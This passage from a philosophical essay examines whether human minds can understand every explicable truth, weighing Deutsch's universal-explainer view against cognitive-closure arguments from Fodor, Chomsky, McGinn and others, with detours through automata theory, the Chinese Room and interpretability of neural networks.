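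This shows that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, but step 3 could still be true. The rat has no second way to represent prime numbers, and we might have no second way to represent something else. Vlerick accepts that parts of the world may be beyond us, and denies only that Fodor and Chomsky have proved it.

Another difficulty is that Fodor's argument, if it works, applies to every possible mind, including the extraterrestrials and superintelligences that supposedly know what we can't. It therefore can't show that our minds are more limited than theirs. The strong claim requires a truth that some possible mind can explain and ours can't, so Fodor would also have to show that different minds have different gaps. If all minds had the same gaps, no mind could explain anything in them, and Deutsch would be right.

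Fodor (1983) points out in *Modularity of Mind* that even a Turing machine has a minimal architecture of tape, executive and reader. Turing machines also have limits, but a universal one can compute anything that any other can. If universal explainers are like this, Deutsch can accept that every mind is bounded and still hold that no other mind understands more than ours could.

The same book contains a more awkward point for him. Logicians have shown how to build computations of any complexity from a few basic operations. Fodor describes two devices that follow the instruction "add *m* to *n*" and produce the same outputs from the same inputs. One adds in a single step, perhaps by measuring voltages, and the other performs a series of smaller operations. But even if someone could build the ability to add from simpler parts, a device might not be able to learn it from experience. Similarly,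 our brains might be able to run the program of a mind that understood some theory, even though nothing we could ever learn would lead us to that program.

Fodor was arguing against associationists, who think the mind learns by linking ideas that occur together. Deutsch isn't an associationist, and conjecture can lead much further than association. But Fodor's question about where new mental structures come from is close to the question of where conjectures come from, which Deutsch leaves open.

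Fodor also suggested that we might be unable to understand thought itself. He believed that parts of the mind are "modules", specialised and largely innate systems such as those for perception and language. Thought and how we form beliefs don't seem to be modular, and he said that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on them. He wondered whether the modules were the only parts of the mind that we have any serious hope of understanding. If we could never understand thought, that would be an important gap. But he was speaking of practicable research, and research on a subject can be impracticable for a long time even if we are capable of understanding it.

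### Can anyone learn a new concept?

Another of Fodor's arguments directly concerns which concepts we have available. Suppose the flexible learner finds out that zibs are the cards that are red and square. She must have tested the hypothesis "zibs are red and square", which she needed the concepts *red*, *square* and *and* to state. She has learnt a new word, and she may have combined the three concepts for the first time, but she could have thought of red squares before the lesson.

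Suppose instead that the cards have dots on them, and that the zibs are the cards with a prime number of dots. A learner who understands division can work this out, because she can form the idea of a number divisible only by 1 and itself. A learner with no concept of division, and nothing to build one from, can't state the hypothesis, so no number of cards could confirm it for her.

Fodor thought that learning any concept requires forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it. A person can only test a hypothesis she can state, and if she can state it, the new concept is only a combination of concepts she already had. On this view, learning never expands the range of what she can think. Any primitive concept, meaning one that can't be broken down into others, must be innate, and experience can only bring it into use.

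A repertoire of this kind can still be infinite. A pianist can play endlessly many tunes, but none will contain a note between two neighbouring keys. Similarly, Chomsky guesses that a slight rewiring of the brain gave humans the basis for "unbounded and creative thought", but he also believes that some questions are mysteries beyond human understanding.

If Fodor is right about learning, the strong claim becomes a serious possibility, though he didn't say he had proved it. In a 1981 passage that Vlerick quotes, Fodor says there is "no guarantee" that our potential concepts include the ones that true science requires, which leaves open the possibility that they do.

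The argument also has the strange consequence that the concept *proton* is innate, because Fodor counted it as primitive and doubted that scientific terms usually have definitions. Vlerick asks whether Aristotle was really born with the building blocks for thinking about protons and computers. If he was, people had these concepts for more than two thousand years before anyone used them, and such a large stock may well include everything science will ever need. Otherwise, people have acquired new primitive concepts since his time, and the argument must contain a mistake. The mistake is most likely the assumption that people can acquire a concept only by confirming a hypothesis they could already state, an assumption that psychologists have examined in experiments with children.

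Rellihan (2005), in *Epistemic Boundedness and The Universality of Thought*, proposes another way to acquire concepts, which Vlerick describes. A beginner in botany can identify elms by relying on an expert, someone who knows no chemistry can identify acidic liquids with litmus paper, and a colour-blind man can pick out red things by asking his wife. Vlerick doubts that these people have gained new concepts, and thinks they have instead gained access to things that their own senses and concepts couldn't pick out. Such access would help against a claim that we can't even detect some property. But Deutsch needs more than this, because a universal explainer has to be able to understand why a liquid is acidic, and a person can use litmus paper without understanding that.

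### What natural selection paid for

Pinker argued in 1997 that evolution gives us a reason to expect gaps in what we can understand. As Boudry and colleagues summarise him, natural selection lacks foresight and tends to produce quick solutions that are good enough for an animal's immediate surroundings. It also strongly disfavours waste, and the brainpower to understand the universe at large would have been wasteful if our ancestors could spread their genes without it. So Pinker asked why we should ever have expected the mind "to grasp all truths". McGinn (2014) makes a similar point in *Mysterianism Revisited*, where one of his tenets is that knowledge is "a matter of biological luck, not divine guarantee".

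John Horgan's criticism of Deutsch in Scientific American rests on the same reasoning, though he doesn't cite Pinker. Horgan predicted that the further science goes, the more we will "descend toward utter befuddlement". He gave string theory as a sign of this, because he had asked physicists for decades what a string is and never got a satisfactory answer. But their failure could also mean that the theory is unfinished or false.

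Pinker's argument shows that nothing guaranteed us a mind fit for every truth, but it doesn't show that we lack one. As in the reply to Horgan, what a brain evolved to do doesn't determine everything it can do. Chomsky's prime numbers are another example. Humans can understand them, though it is hard to believe that doing so helped anyone on the savannah have more children.

Fodor's view that concepts are innate also fits badly with Pinker's argument. If *proton* were innate, selection would have produced, or at least failed to remove, a concept that was useless in the Stone Age. Pinker supposes that selection is much more economical than that. Someone who doubts that we can understand everything can hold that our concepts are innate or that they serve only our ancestors' needs, but it is hard to hold both. Chomsky avoids the problem because he doesn't think selection shaped the core of human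 language. He guesses that it took its form by following laws of nature, much as a snowflake does.

Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Boudry and colleagues quote Nicholas Rescher, who held that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve "must be an intelligible world". Large brains use a lot of energy, so they probably wouldn't have evolved unless they helped our ancestors understand their surroundings. This is a good reason to think that we can understand rivers, antelopes and other people, but a much weaker reason to think that we can understand things our ancestors never had to deal with, such as quantum theory.

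### Understanding by combining parts

McGinn tries to describe the obstacle itself, as Deutsch demands. He conjectures that people can understand something only by finding its basic elements and the laws by which they combine, as physicists do with particles, linguists with words, and geometers with lines and planes. He calls this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. If he is right, and some part of nature doesn't work this way, we can't understand that part. This would establish the strong claim, and Pinker was sympathetic to it. But McGinn admits that a full theory of how we think isn't realistic for now, and he offers CALM as a "stab" at what one would look like. Vlerick objects that sciences that rely on statistics, such as economics, epidemiology and climate science, don't seem to fit the pattern. McGinn could broaden it to cover them, perhaps by counting patients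 as the elements of an epidemic and rates of infection as its laws. But the more he broadens it, the harder it becomes to find anything explicable that doesn't fit, and if everything explicable fits, the conjecture doesn't show that any of it is beyond our understanding.

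## The view that limits are real but can be pushed back with tools and other people

McGinn surveyed what human bodies can do. We walk naturally, we learn to swim with some effort, and flying "shouldn't even be attempted". He thought we could survey our minds in the same way and find out what we are hopeless at. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. He adds that nobody should estimate how much a crane can lift from its operator's strength.

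Vlerick, Boudry and Edis take a position between Deutsch's and Chomsky's. They accept that the structure of the brain limits what it can do by itself. But they think people can push these limits back with tools and one another's help, and that nobody knows how far.

### Bare brains and scaffolded brains

Boudry and colleagues distinguish a bare brain, which works alone, from one scaffolded by notation, instruments, computers and other people, which extend what it can do. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with bare eyes, but a suitable camera turns it into colours we can see. Whether humans are "closed" to ultraviolet depends on whether we count what the camera lets us see.

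People who hold this view think tools can push back the limits of thought. A scientist can't work out in her head how the whole climate behaves, because oceans, clouds and ice all affect one another. But she can write equations for the parts and have a computer work out what they do together.

McGinn could object that scaffolding only adds power, and that no amount of power helps a mind that thinks in the wrong way. Vlerick answers that scaffolding also changes how people think. Kant argued that humans could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. If he was right about the unaided mind, Einstein should not have been able to conceive of relativity, but with the help of mathematics he did. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we cannot get beyond our intuitions. It is less clear that mathematics gave Einstein a way of thinking his brain could not otherwise have had.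 Kant may have underestimated the unaided mind, and mathematics may only have helped Einstein to use it.

The aids themselves may also be limited. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, accepts that our tools and our technology improve each other and that this has greatly enlarged what we can do. But he suspects that human language is badly limited, and that mathematics may share its limits because people ultimately formulate it in language. The ultraviolet camera works because someone can translate ultraviolet into colours. If some truth could not be translated into any notation that humans can read, a better notation of the same general kind would not help. Wolpert gives no example of such a truth, and we would hardly expect him to, but his worry means that many successful aids might all share the same gap.

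### What a group understands

Other people may be the most important aid to understanding. A scientist relies on her colleagues and on earlier researchers, so a group can work out what none of its members could alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension". Boudry and colleagues report that he considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals understand things, and that he blames this on our admiration for the lone genius.

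Their examples are the discoveries of the Higgs boson and of gravitational waves. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of either discovery, but the scientific community does. One person can still understand the main idea of each, though. For example, a physicist who can't design the magnets at a particle collider can follow the explanation of how the Higgs field gives particles mass.

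Suppose instead that the true theory of some brain disease has a thousand linked steps, and that each of a hundred specialists understands ten of them. When a doctor asks what would happen if step 400 were different, the specialists pass their partial results from one to the next and give her the right answer. The group can use the theory and check it, but nobody in it can say why the first step leads to the last. Rees could fairly say this is what worried him. Dennett may be right that we should call it understanding anyway, but that wouldn't support Deutsch, whose claim is about individuals.

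*Peak Intelligence* (2019), a blog post about an earlier essay by Boudry, raises the related question of whether there is a limit to how much complexity people can manage, as opposed to how much of reality they can comprehend. Each specialist who joins a group has to explain her results to someone else, so the group could struggle even if every member understood her own part perfectly.

### A wall or a swamp

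McGinn and Chomsky write as if a question is either within our reach or forever beyond it. Boudry and colleagues call the point where inquiry would have to stop a hard limit, and compare it to a wall. They think a soft limit is more likely, and compare it to a swamp where each step takes more effort than the one before but another step is always possible. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who said the task gets harder with every advance in science.

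Suppose that the first discovery in some field takes a year, and that each later one takes twice as long as the last. The tenth takes 512 years and the twentieth more than half a million. The next discovery never becomes impossible, so this isn't cognitive closure, which requires an obstacle in principle, though the difference might matter little in practice to people waiting for the twentieth.

Boudry and colleagues expect science to slow down gradually, as if in a swamp, rather than stop at a definite limit. They see "no discrete limit in sight" because scientists have always seemed able to get past a mystery, often by comparing it with something they already understood. But we probably couldn't see the kind of limit Chomsky has in mind. His example is a rat in a maze that can only be solved using prime numbers. The rat takes wrong turns without knowing that there is a rule to find. If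 we lacked a concept in the same way, scientists might go on publishing good work in every field they could think of and not notice that anything was missing.

### The alien anthropologists

In *Human intelligence*, Boudry (2019) imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth about 40,000 years ago to report on our prospects. They find small bands of hunter-gatherers who have no writing or mathematics and are wrong about the causes of disease and the seasons. In the 2020 version, some of the visitors argue that because humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, evolution has built flat geometry and everyday mechanics into their brains. These visitors conclude that, unless human biology changes, humans will never understand curved space-time or wave functions, the mathematical objects that describe particles in quantum mechanics.

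Our biology has hardly changed since then, and universities now teach both subjects. The visitors were right about how our brains evolved, but they wrongly predicted what we would do with them. Their mistake is enough to refute the kind of prediction that infers what people will never understand directly from what their brains evolved to handle. Pinker's argument from natural selection is of this kind if we read it as a proof.

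There could still be a limit, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the visitors had said the same about chimpanzees, they would have been right so far. The story is also bound to make us look good, since Boudry could only build it around things we have since understood. If the visitors had listed a hundred truths that we would never reach, and we had now reached sixty of them, we would know that sixty of their predictions were wrong, but we would not know what the other forty were about.

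Wolpert uses other species to argue for the opposite conclusion. Every other species that has ever lived on Earth lacks the ability to understand some part of reality, so he infers that ours very probably does too. He uses Laplace's rule of succession: if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next one has it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a billion species, this differs from certainty by about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. It would also support the false conclusion that humans almost certainly don't understand prime numbers, because none of those species did.

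Dennett raised another objection to comparisons with animals in a debate that Boudry moderated. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime, but it can't understand the question either, whereas humans can ask questions and improve them. Boudry wonders whether there could really be questions that we understand perfectly well but could never answer. This is a problem for McGinn, who names the questions he thinks we can't answer, but not for Chomsky, who suspects that we may be unable to formulate the right question. Boudry concedes that there may be "unknown unknowns" of this sort, some of them permanent, and replies only that we can't say anything about them.

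### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Boudry and colleagues test their view against quantum mechanics, perhaps the theory most notorious for making no sense. They assume that physicists have representational access to it, because its predictions are so accurate, and argue that physicists also have some imaginative access and can gain more.

Quantum mechanics is hard to grasp even in simple cases, such as when a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes. If an experimenter blocks either route, the particle arrives by the other a quarter of the time. With both routes open, she can make it arrive every time or never by adjusting their lengths, although we would expect it to arrive half the time. The theory gives each route an "amplitude", here of size 1/2, whose square is the probability of arriving when only that route is open, 1/4. When both routes are open, we add the amplitudes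 before squaring. If they have the same sign, the probability is (1/2 + 1/2)<sup>2</sup> = 1, and if they have opposite signs, it is (1/2 − 1/2)<sup>2</sup> = 0. (In general amplitudes are complex numbers, but plus and minus are enough here.) A student can learn this sum in a few minutes and still find it absurd that opening a second route can stop the particle from arriving.

Metaphors can make such things less strange. J. J. Thomson compared the atom to a plum pudding, and Ernest Rutherford compared it to the solar system. Teachers still use the solar system comparison and then show students where it fails. Metaphors can also build on one another. The solar system was once a bizarre idea itself, and Newton made it easier to grasp by describing a cannonball fired from a mountain fast enough to go into orbit.

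Some comparisons are more than temporary aids. For example, someone who understands why a sharp click has no definite pitch already understands most of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A note has to last for a while to have a definite pitch, and something similar holds for every wave. If Δ*x* is the spread of the wave's position and Δ*k* is the spread of its wave number, which measures how closely packed its crests are, then Δ*x*Δ*k* is at least 1/2. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum *p* equals *ħk*, where *ħ* is a constant of nature. Multiplying by *ħ* shows that Δ*x*Δ*p* is at least *ħ*/2, which is the uncertainty principle.

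Physicists can also change the mathematics. They usually describe a quantum state as a vector in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but they can instead use a Wigner function, which gives a number to each combination of position and momentum. This looks much like an ordinary table of probabilities, except that some of the numbers can be negative. Both descriptions give the same predictions, but the Wigner function suggests different ways to picture and approach a problem. Few physicists learn it, because it is less useful in the rest of physics.

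Training also helps people understand the theory. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results, while an expert often senses that a conclusion is wrong before she can say why, and knows roughly what answer to expect before she calculates it. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that she ever grasps the theory completely. They conclude that any limit here would be like a swamp. Vlerick and Boudry were less hopeful in 2017, when they called superposition, in which a particle is in two places at once, a good candidate for something we could never grasp intuitively.

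Boudry and colleagues make a good case that intuition can improve. But part of an expert's intuition may be about the calculations rather than the world, much as an experienced accountant can sense that a total is wrong. Boudry and colleagues also say that physicists don't try to agree on a "true" picture of a quantum state. By Deutsch's standard, someone who rejects his many universes and has nothing to put in their place can predict what the detector will do but can't yet explain it.

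### Who has to prove what?

Boudry and colleagues therefore challenge anyone who says a problem is forever beyond us to show that "no possible combination of mind extension devices" would bring us any closer to a solution. This includes devices that nobody has invented yet. Just twenty aids can be combined in more than a million ways.

The challenge is severe, but a believer in closure doesn't have to check the combinations one at a time, just as Turing didn't have to check every program. In *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn (2025) gives a general argument of this kind about bats, which find their way by echo. He argues that we can know what an experience is like only if we have similar experiences, so thinking alone can't tell us what it is like to be a bat. If he is right, no aid that only helps us think can overcome this limit. But he allows that we could overcome it by being given the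 bat's experiences, and a device that gave them to us would be a mind extension. It is unclear whether the device's user would still be one of "us", and whether knowing what an experience is like amounts to having an explanation of anything.

Boudry and colleagues also find a paradox in McGinn's claim about consciousness. To know that we can't explain it, he would have to know what consciousness is like, how our minds work and why the two don't match, which is more than his theory allows. I think "paradox" would be too strong if he needed only partial knowledge.

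A locksmith can know enough about a safe to be sure a hairpin won't open it, even if she doesn't know the combination. But McGinn hasn't shown that he knows that much about the mind.

Dennett put a similar challenge to Chomsky much earlier. In *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, a part of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) imagines a five-hundred-page book of short sentences that an ordinary literate person would accept as good English. He asks whether there is any good reason to think she would be unable, in principle, to understand it. It is hard to think of one if the book explains its terms. But Fodor would deny that every concept can be explained in words the reader already has, and many people have read every sentence of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

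Deutsch has a matching burden, because he has to hold that for every explicable truth, some combination of aids would let us understand it. The only way to avoid both burdens is to leave the question open, as Vlerick and Boudry do when they say in a footnote that they haven't shown that the human mind can understand everything.

### Between Deutsch and Chomsky

The middle view resembles Deutsch's in places. Boudry and colleagues raise the possibility that other animals are limited in the way an adding machine is, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer. But they also allow that inquiry might one day end, that some parts of reality might never have a complete theory, and that nobody might be able to grasp some of the theories we do find. Deutsch denies all of this for anything that can be explained.

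Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that some ways of representing the world may be inaccessible to us even if no part of the world is. Alien scientists might have a theory of gravity that we could never follow, while we had a good theory of our own. We would have access to everything the aliens did, but they could understand an explanation that we couldn't. A universal explainer could understand every explanation, so even this case would refute Deutsch's claim that humans are universal explainers.

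Boudry and colleagues disagree with Chomsky about what biology can tell us. He thinks we might find our limits by studying the innate parts of the mind. They think such a study would miss most of what matters, because what we can understand also depends on aids that don't exist yet.

Chomsky has a good reply to the claim that these aids are open-ended. He writes, in answer to Deutsch, that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". English is infinite but doesn't include Greek, and the whole numbers go on forever without including the numbers between them. People might likewise keep inventing aids forever without inventing the one they needed. But this only shows that a limit is possible. To locate it, we would have to know which aids a human brain can learn to use, and nobody examining a hunter's brain 40,000 years ago could have told that brains like it would one day use algebra.

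## Whether universal computation brings universal understanding

Pencil and paper are an unusual aid because we know exactly how far they extend our ability to compute. With enough of both, and enough time, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can by following its instructions by hand. This may not mean that she can also understand every explanation that any mind can.

In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer comes close to saying that universal computation brings universal understanding. He says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac can, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that broadly the same is true of minds. If we met aliens with a billion-year head start, he thinks we could come to grips with whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large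 notebook".

### Where differences in kind stop

Some machines can do things that others can't, however long those others run. Suppose a machine reads a string of letters from left to right and must accept it only if it consists of some *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. It should accept *aabb* and *aaabbb* but reject *aaabb*.

A finite automaton can't always check whether a run of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s, just as it can't always check whether brackets balance. Suppose an automaton has five states and we run it on one *a*, then start again with two, and so on up to six. There are six strings but only five states, so at least two of the strings must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are the strings of two *a*'s and five *a*'s. If two *b*'s follow, the automaton will either accept both *aabb* and *aaaaabb* or reject both, when it should accept only the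 first. An automaton with a million states makes the same kind of mistake on longer strings.

A Turing machine with a small table of rules can check whether a string of any length is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. It first checks that no *a* comes after a *b*. Then it repeatedly crosses out one *a* and one *b*, and it accepts the string if the two letters run out together.

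There is also a level in between. Some machines can store symbols only in a pile and can see only the top one. Such a machine can add a symbol to the pile for each *a* and remove one for each *b*, so it can compare two numbers. But it can't check for equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, because by the time it reaches the *c*'s it has used up the pile. A Turing machine can do this too. (Chomsky helped to work out these levels in the 1950s, when he sorted grammars by the kind of machine that could recognise their sentences.)

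Nobody knows how to build a machine that can compute more than a Turing machine can. A second tape or a thousand heads would make a machine faster, but wouldn't let it compute anything new. Mathematicians can describe stronger machines, such as one that contains the answer to every question about whether a program will stop. *The Broad Conception of Computation*, by the philosopher Jack Copeland, discusses imaginary machines of this sort and argues that Turing never claimed that no machine could compute more than his. Deutsch says physics rules such machines out. In *The Deutsch Files II*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he said that aliens from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, "but that's it". He added that this follows from the best physics we know, which could be wrong.

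This is the ceiling Aaronson described. If minds have one too, a chimpanzee may be like the automaton and a person like the machine with a tape. The question is whether anything about computers gives us reason to think so.

### Executing is not grasping

Turing was trying to capture what a human clerk can do by following rules. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method, and its key requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that it demand "no insight or ingenuity". People can carry out any computation precisely because they never need to understand what they are doing, which makes the inference from computation to understanding look much less promising.

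The Ackermann function shows how far apart the two can be. It takes two whole numbers, and three rules define it:

- A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1)
- A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1)) in all other cases

To find A(1, 1), a clerk replaces it with A(0, A(1, 0)). He then replaces A(1, 0) with A(0, 1), which is 2, leaving A(0, 2), which is 3. With endless paper and far more time than the universe has existed, he could find A(4, 2), which has 19,729 digits, in the same way. He would have the right answer but might have no idea why it was so large.

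A mathematician can explain the size of the result without executing the program. When *m* is 1, the function adds 2 to *n*. When *m* is 2, it roughly doubles *n*, and when *m* is 3, it raises 2 to a power. Each increase in *m* repeats the previous operation, so when *m* is 4 the function builds towers of powers, and A(4, 2) is 2<sup>65536</sup> − 3. The clerk has executed the program without gaining this understanding of the result.

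The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about language in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room while people outside pass him questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in an English rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. If the rulebook covered an alien theory of physics, he would answer questions about that correctly too.

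Deutsch has a good reply, which is that a person never has to remain a mere clerk. Someone working through the Ackermann function might notice that A(3, 0), A(3, 1), A(3, 2) and A(3, 3) are 5, 13, 29 and 61. He might guess that each is 3 less than a power of two, predict that the next will be 125, confirm this, and then look for the reason in the rules. Someone who watched a superior mind's thoughts in slow motion could study them the same way. But in this reply, understanding comes from guessing. If there were a pattern he could never guess, executing more steps would give him more numbers without helping him understand it.

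*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) makes a stronger claim about people. It holds that we are universal in the basic operations of our own thought, and not just in our ability to follow the rules of some universal system. A mind like this with unlimited resources could express every possible computation and therefore, on this argument, every possible concept. The program would then be part of the person's thinking and not just marks on a page. (The same paper warns that we shouldn't assume unlimited resources when we ask whether actual humans learn concepts.)

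If this is right, Fodor's worry that some concepts lie outside our repertoire is much weaker. But a person can still express something without understanding it. The three Ackermann rules express the whole function, and the clerk can easily hold all three in mind. He can think about the function and apply it to any numbers, and still not understand why A(4, 2) is so large.

### The person and the notebook

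Many philosophers have replied to Searle that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Even if this is true, it doesn't help Egan. A woman who worked through the aliens' thoughts in an enormous notebook would be doing the job of a computer chip. Any understanding that resulted would belong to an alien mind running on her and her notebook, and she might find the aliens' theory as baffling as before.

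Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The man would then be the whole system, but he still couldn't say what a single Chinese character meant. Searle's critics can reply that there are now two minds in one head, only one of which understands Chinese. This dispute hardly matters for Deutsch's purposes, because the English-speaking man doesn't understand Chinese on either account.

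People can still understand what they work out on paper. A girl who multiplies 47 by 36 writes down 282 and 1,410 and adds them to get 1,692. She may not be able to do this in her head, but she knows why 1,410 ends in a zero, and she can say at once that 47 × 37 would be 47 more. The paper stores her own thoughts, so she can return to them and continue reasoning, whereas the man in the room can only use his notes to look up what to write next.

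So whether a notebook helps someone understand depends on what she can do with its contents. Deutsch needs every explanation to be like the multiplication, where a person can take in each part and see how it bears on the others, even if she never has all of it in mind at once. Harald Striepe, a reader who commented on Egan's interview, doubted this. He wrote that conscious understanding, unlike executing one task after another, requires a certain amount of simultaneous modelling, and so enough working memory. Computational universality can't settle who is right, because a machine can compute its answer while reading only one square of its tape at a time.

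### Given programs and invented ones

The machine U from the opening section could add or sort only because someone wrote the right table on its tape. A universal explainer that is the first to discover something has no one to write the table for it. Another reader of the interview, signing as D, pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka plays about 400 rating points better. With that advantage, Rybka would score about ten points in eleven games against Chessmaster. The computer can run either program because it is universal, but universality isn't enough for it to find the better program when given the worse one.

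In a better example, Deutsch told Naval that programmers have huge amounts of computer power but still don't know how to simulate an ecosystem that evolves the way real life does. Their simulated organisms improve for a while and then always stop. He first noticed the problem at a lecture about robots that learned to walk, sometimes in ways their makers hadn't foreseen. He wondered what the robots would be doing in a year or two, then realised they would do nothing new unless a graduate student thought of it.

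These programs all run on universal computers, so a search can get stuck even when the machine running it is universal. Deutsch thinks human creativity is open-ended in the way that real evolution is. But someone who sees humans as limited explainers can say that we are like the simulations and just haven't reached the point where we stop improving.

One kind of search, however, never gets stuck. A clerk can write out every possible string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. He will write "isotope" just after the three-billionth string. If he adds spaces, digits and punctuation, he will eventually write down every explanation that anyone could put into words, including the aliens'. So, if we ignore the time it takes, humans can invent any theory that can be written down.

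The clerk will also write every false theory and a great deal of gibberish, so he has to recognise the true theory when he gets to it. In 1600 a clerk could have written "isotope" and gone straight on to the next string, because the word would have meant nothing to him. He could pass over a whole theory in the same way, since a page of alien physics would look like nonsense to a clerk who lacked the concepts to read it. If we ignore the time needed to write all the strings, the harder part of discovery is telling a good explanation from a bad one, which again requires understanding.

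Deutsch doesn't think people search blindly. He told Naval that knowledge grows from problems, by which he means clashes between ideas. One of his examples is Mercury's orbit, which didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Some astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and others could then work out where that planet had to be and gradually rule it out. A problem like this narrows the search greatly, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the solution. Astronomers knew about the mismatch for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it.

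This objection is much weaker if we ask only what people can understand once someone else has invented it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier work on an "alien space of science", research directions that make sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once someone has formulated a hypothesis of this kind, human scientists can express it, evaluate it and add it to what they know. If every theory we would have missed were like this, we could understand everything explicable with outside help. Deutsch can't rely on that help, though, because he says that we can also create every explanation ourselves.

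### Turing had a definition

Turing could prove that some Turing machines are universal because he had defined exactly what a Turing machine is. Before him, mathematicians had only an informal idea of a method that anyone could follow without insight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, he replaced this idea with an exact definition, as did the logician Alonzo Church. Their definitions looked very different but picked out the same set of mathematical functions, which is a good reason to believe that both had captured what mathematicians had meant.

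Nobody has defined a set of explanations precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary helps us choose between two explanations, but it doesn't define such a set.

Deutsch can reply that a claim may be true before anyone can state it exactly. People calculated for thousands of years before Turing defined computation in 1936, and his definition didn't change what they could calculate. That is fair, but an exact definition can also show that a reasonable hope was mistaken. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a method that would decide whether any given statement in formal logic was valid. Once Church and Turing had defined exactly what a method was, they could prove that no such method existed. An exact account of explanation might similarly refute Deutsch's conjecture, or it might confirm it.

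### What Deutsch's argument rests on

Deutsch doesn't infer universal understanding directly from universal computation. When Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, Deutsch said the reason was "twofold", one half about hardware and the other about software. The computer scientist's theorem belongs to the hardware half. A contributor to the forum LessWrong called alanf pointed out that Deutsch also wrote of possible levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which would make little sense if he thought every universal computer was a universal explainer.

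He guessed, in remarks to Patel, that someone could program an ape with a fully human intellect. This would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, but he thinks its brain has enough memory because humans never use all of theirs at once. So in his view, an ape has hardware that could support an explainer, but isn't one because it has the wrong program.

Universal computation still lets Deutsch set hardware aside, because any limit on human understanding that more speed and memory wouldn't remove must lie in our program. Alanf asks where such a limit could come from. Apes seem to provide an answer, since Deutsch attributes their limit to their program. Deutsch could reply that we can change our program, which apes can't do by themselves. But we would have to change it by learning, since a surgeon who replaced someone's program with an alien's would arguably have replaced the person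 too.

The argument therefore rests on the claim that the human program has made the jump to universality in explanation. Deutsch supports this with the comparison to numerals and alphabets, the enormous range of what people have explained so far, and the lack of a good account of where human understanding would stop. These are reasons to take the claim seriously, but none is a result in the theory of computation.

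Alanf also argues that if people can write an AGI, they can simulate it, and that if they don't know how to write one, there won't be any. This assumes that people understand the minds they build. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how neural networks, the systems behind most of today's AI, learn from large amounts of data without anyone writing a plan for how they should do their tasks. The people who train a network typically don't know how it does its task, even though they can read every number inside it.

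### Explanatory complexity classes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi study interpretability, the attempt to find out how such networks work. They noticed that the field depends on an assumption much like Deutsch's, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. In both forms, people may use memory devices and other tools, and take as long as they need.

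Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose sorting minds into explanatory complexity classes by the explanations they can deal with, as computer scientists sort machines by the strings they can recognise. A mind would be explanatorily universal if it could understand and explain any other intelligence of an equivalent class. This is the clearest attempt so far to turn Deutsch's comparison of minds with computers into a claim that could be proved. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define an explanatory complexity class or say how anyone would show that two minds belong to the same one. They don't argue that the principle is true, and they invite complexity theorists and philosophers to formalise it and try to prove it.

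The usefulness of this principle depends heavily on how the class is defined. If the class contains only thermostats, the principle is true but useless. A class also may not contain a machine that is universal for it. No finite automaton can imitate all the others, for example, because some always have more states than it does. There can also be a more powerful class above a given one, as Turing machines are above pushdown automata (finite automata with a stack). A proof that humans can understand every mind in our own class could therefore still leave open whether aliens belong to a higher one. To rule that out, Deutsch would also need to prove that there is only one class of explainers.

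Explanation may also be harder to define than computation was. Whether a function is computable doesn't depend on who computes it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and what she wants to do with the answer. They connect understanding with compression, since an explanation lets us reproduce many observations from something much shorter, but they admit that compression isn't enough. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it better.

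No one seems to have defined these classes since. The nearest later result is about the length of explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have a short explanation that is completely faithful to its behaviour. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from a given input.

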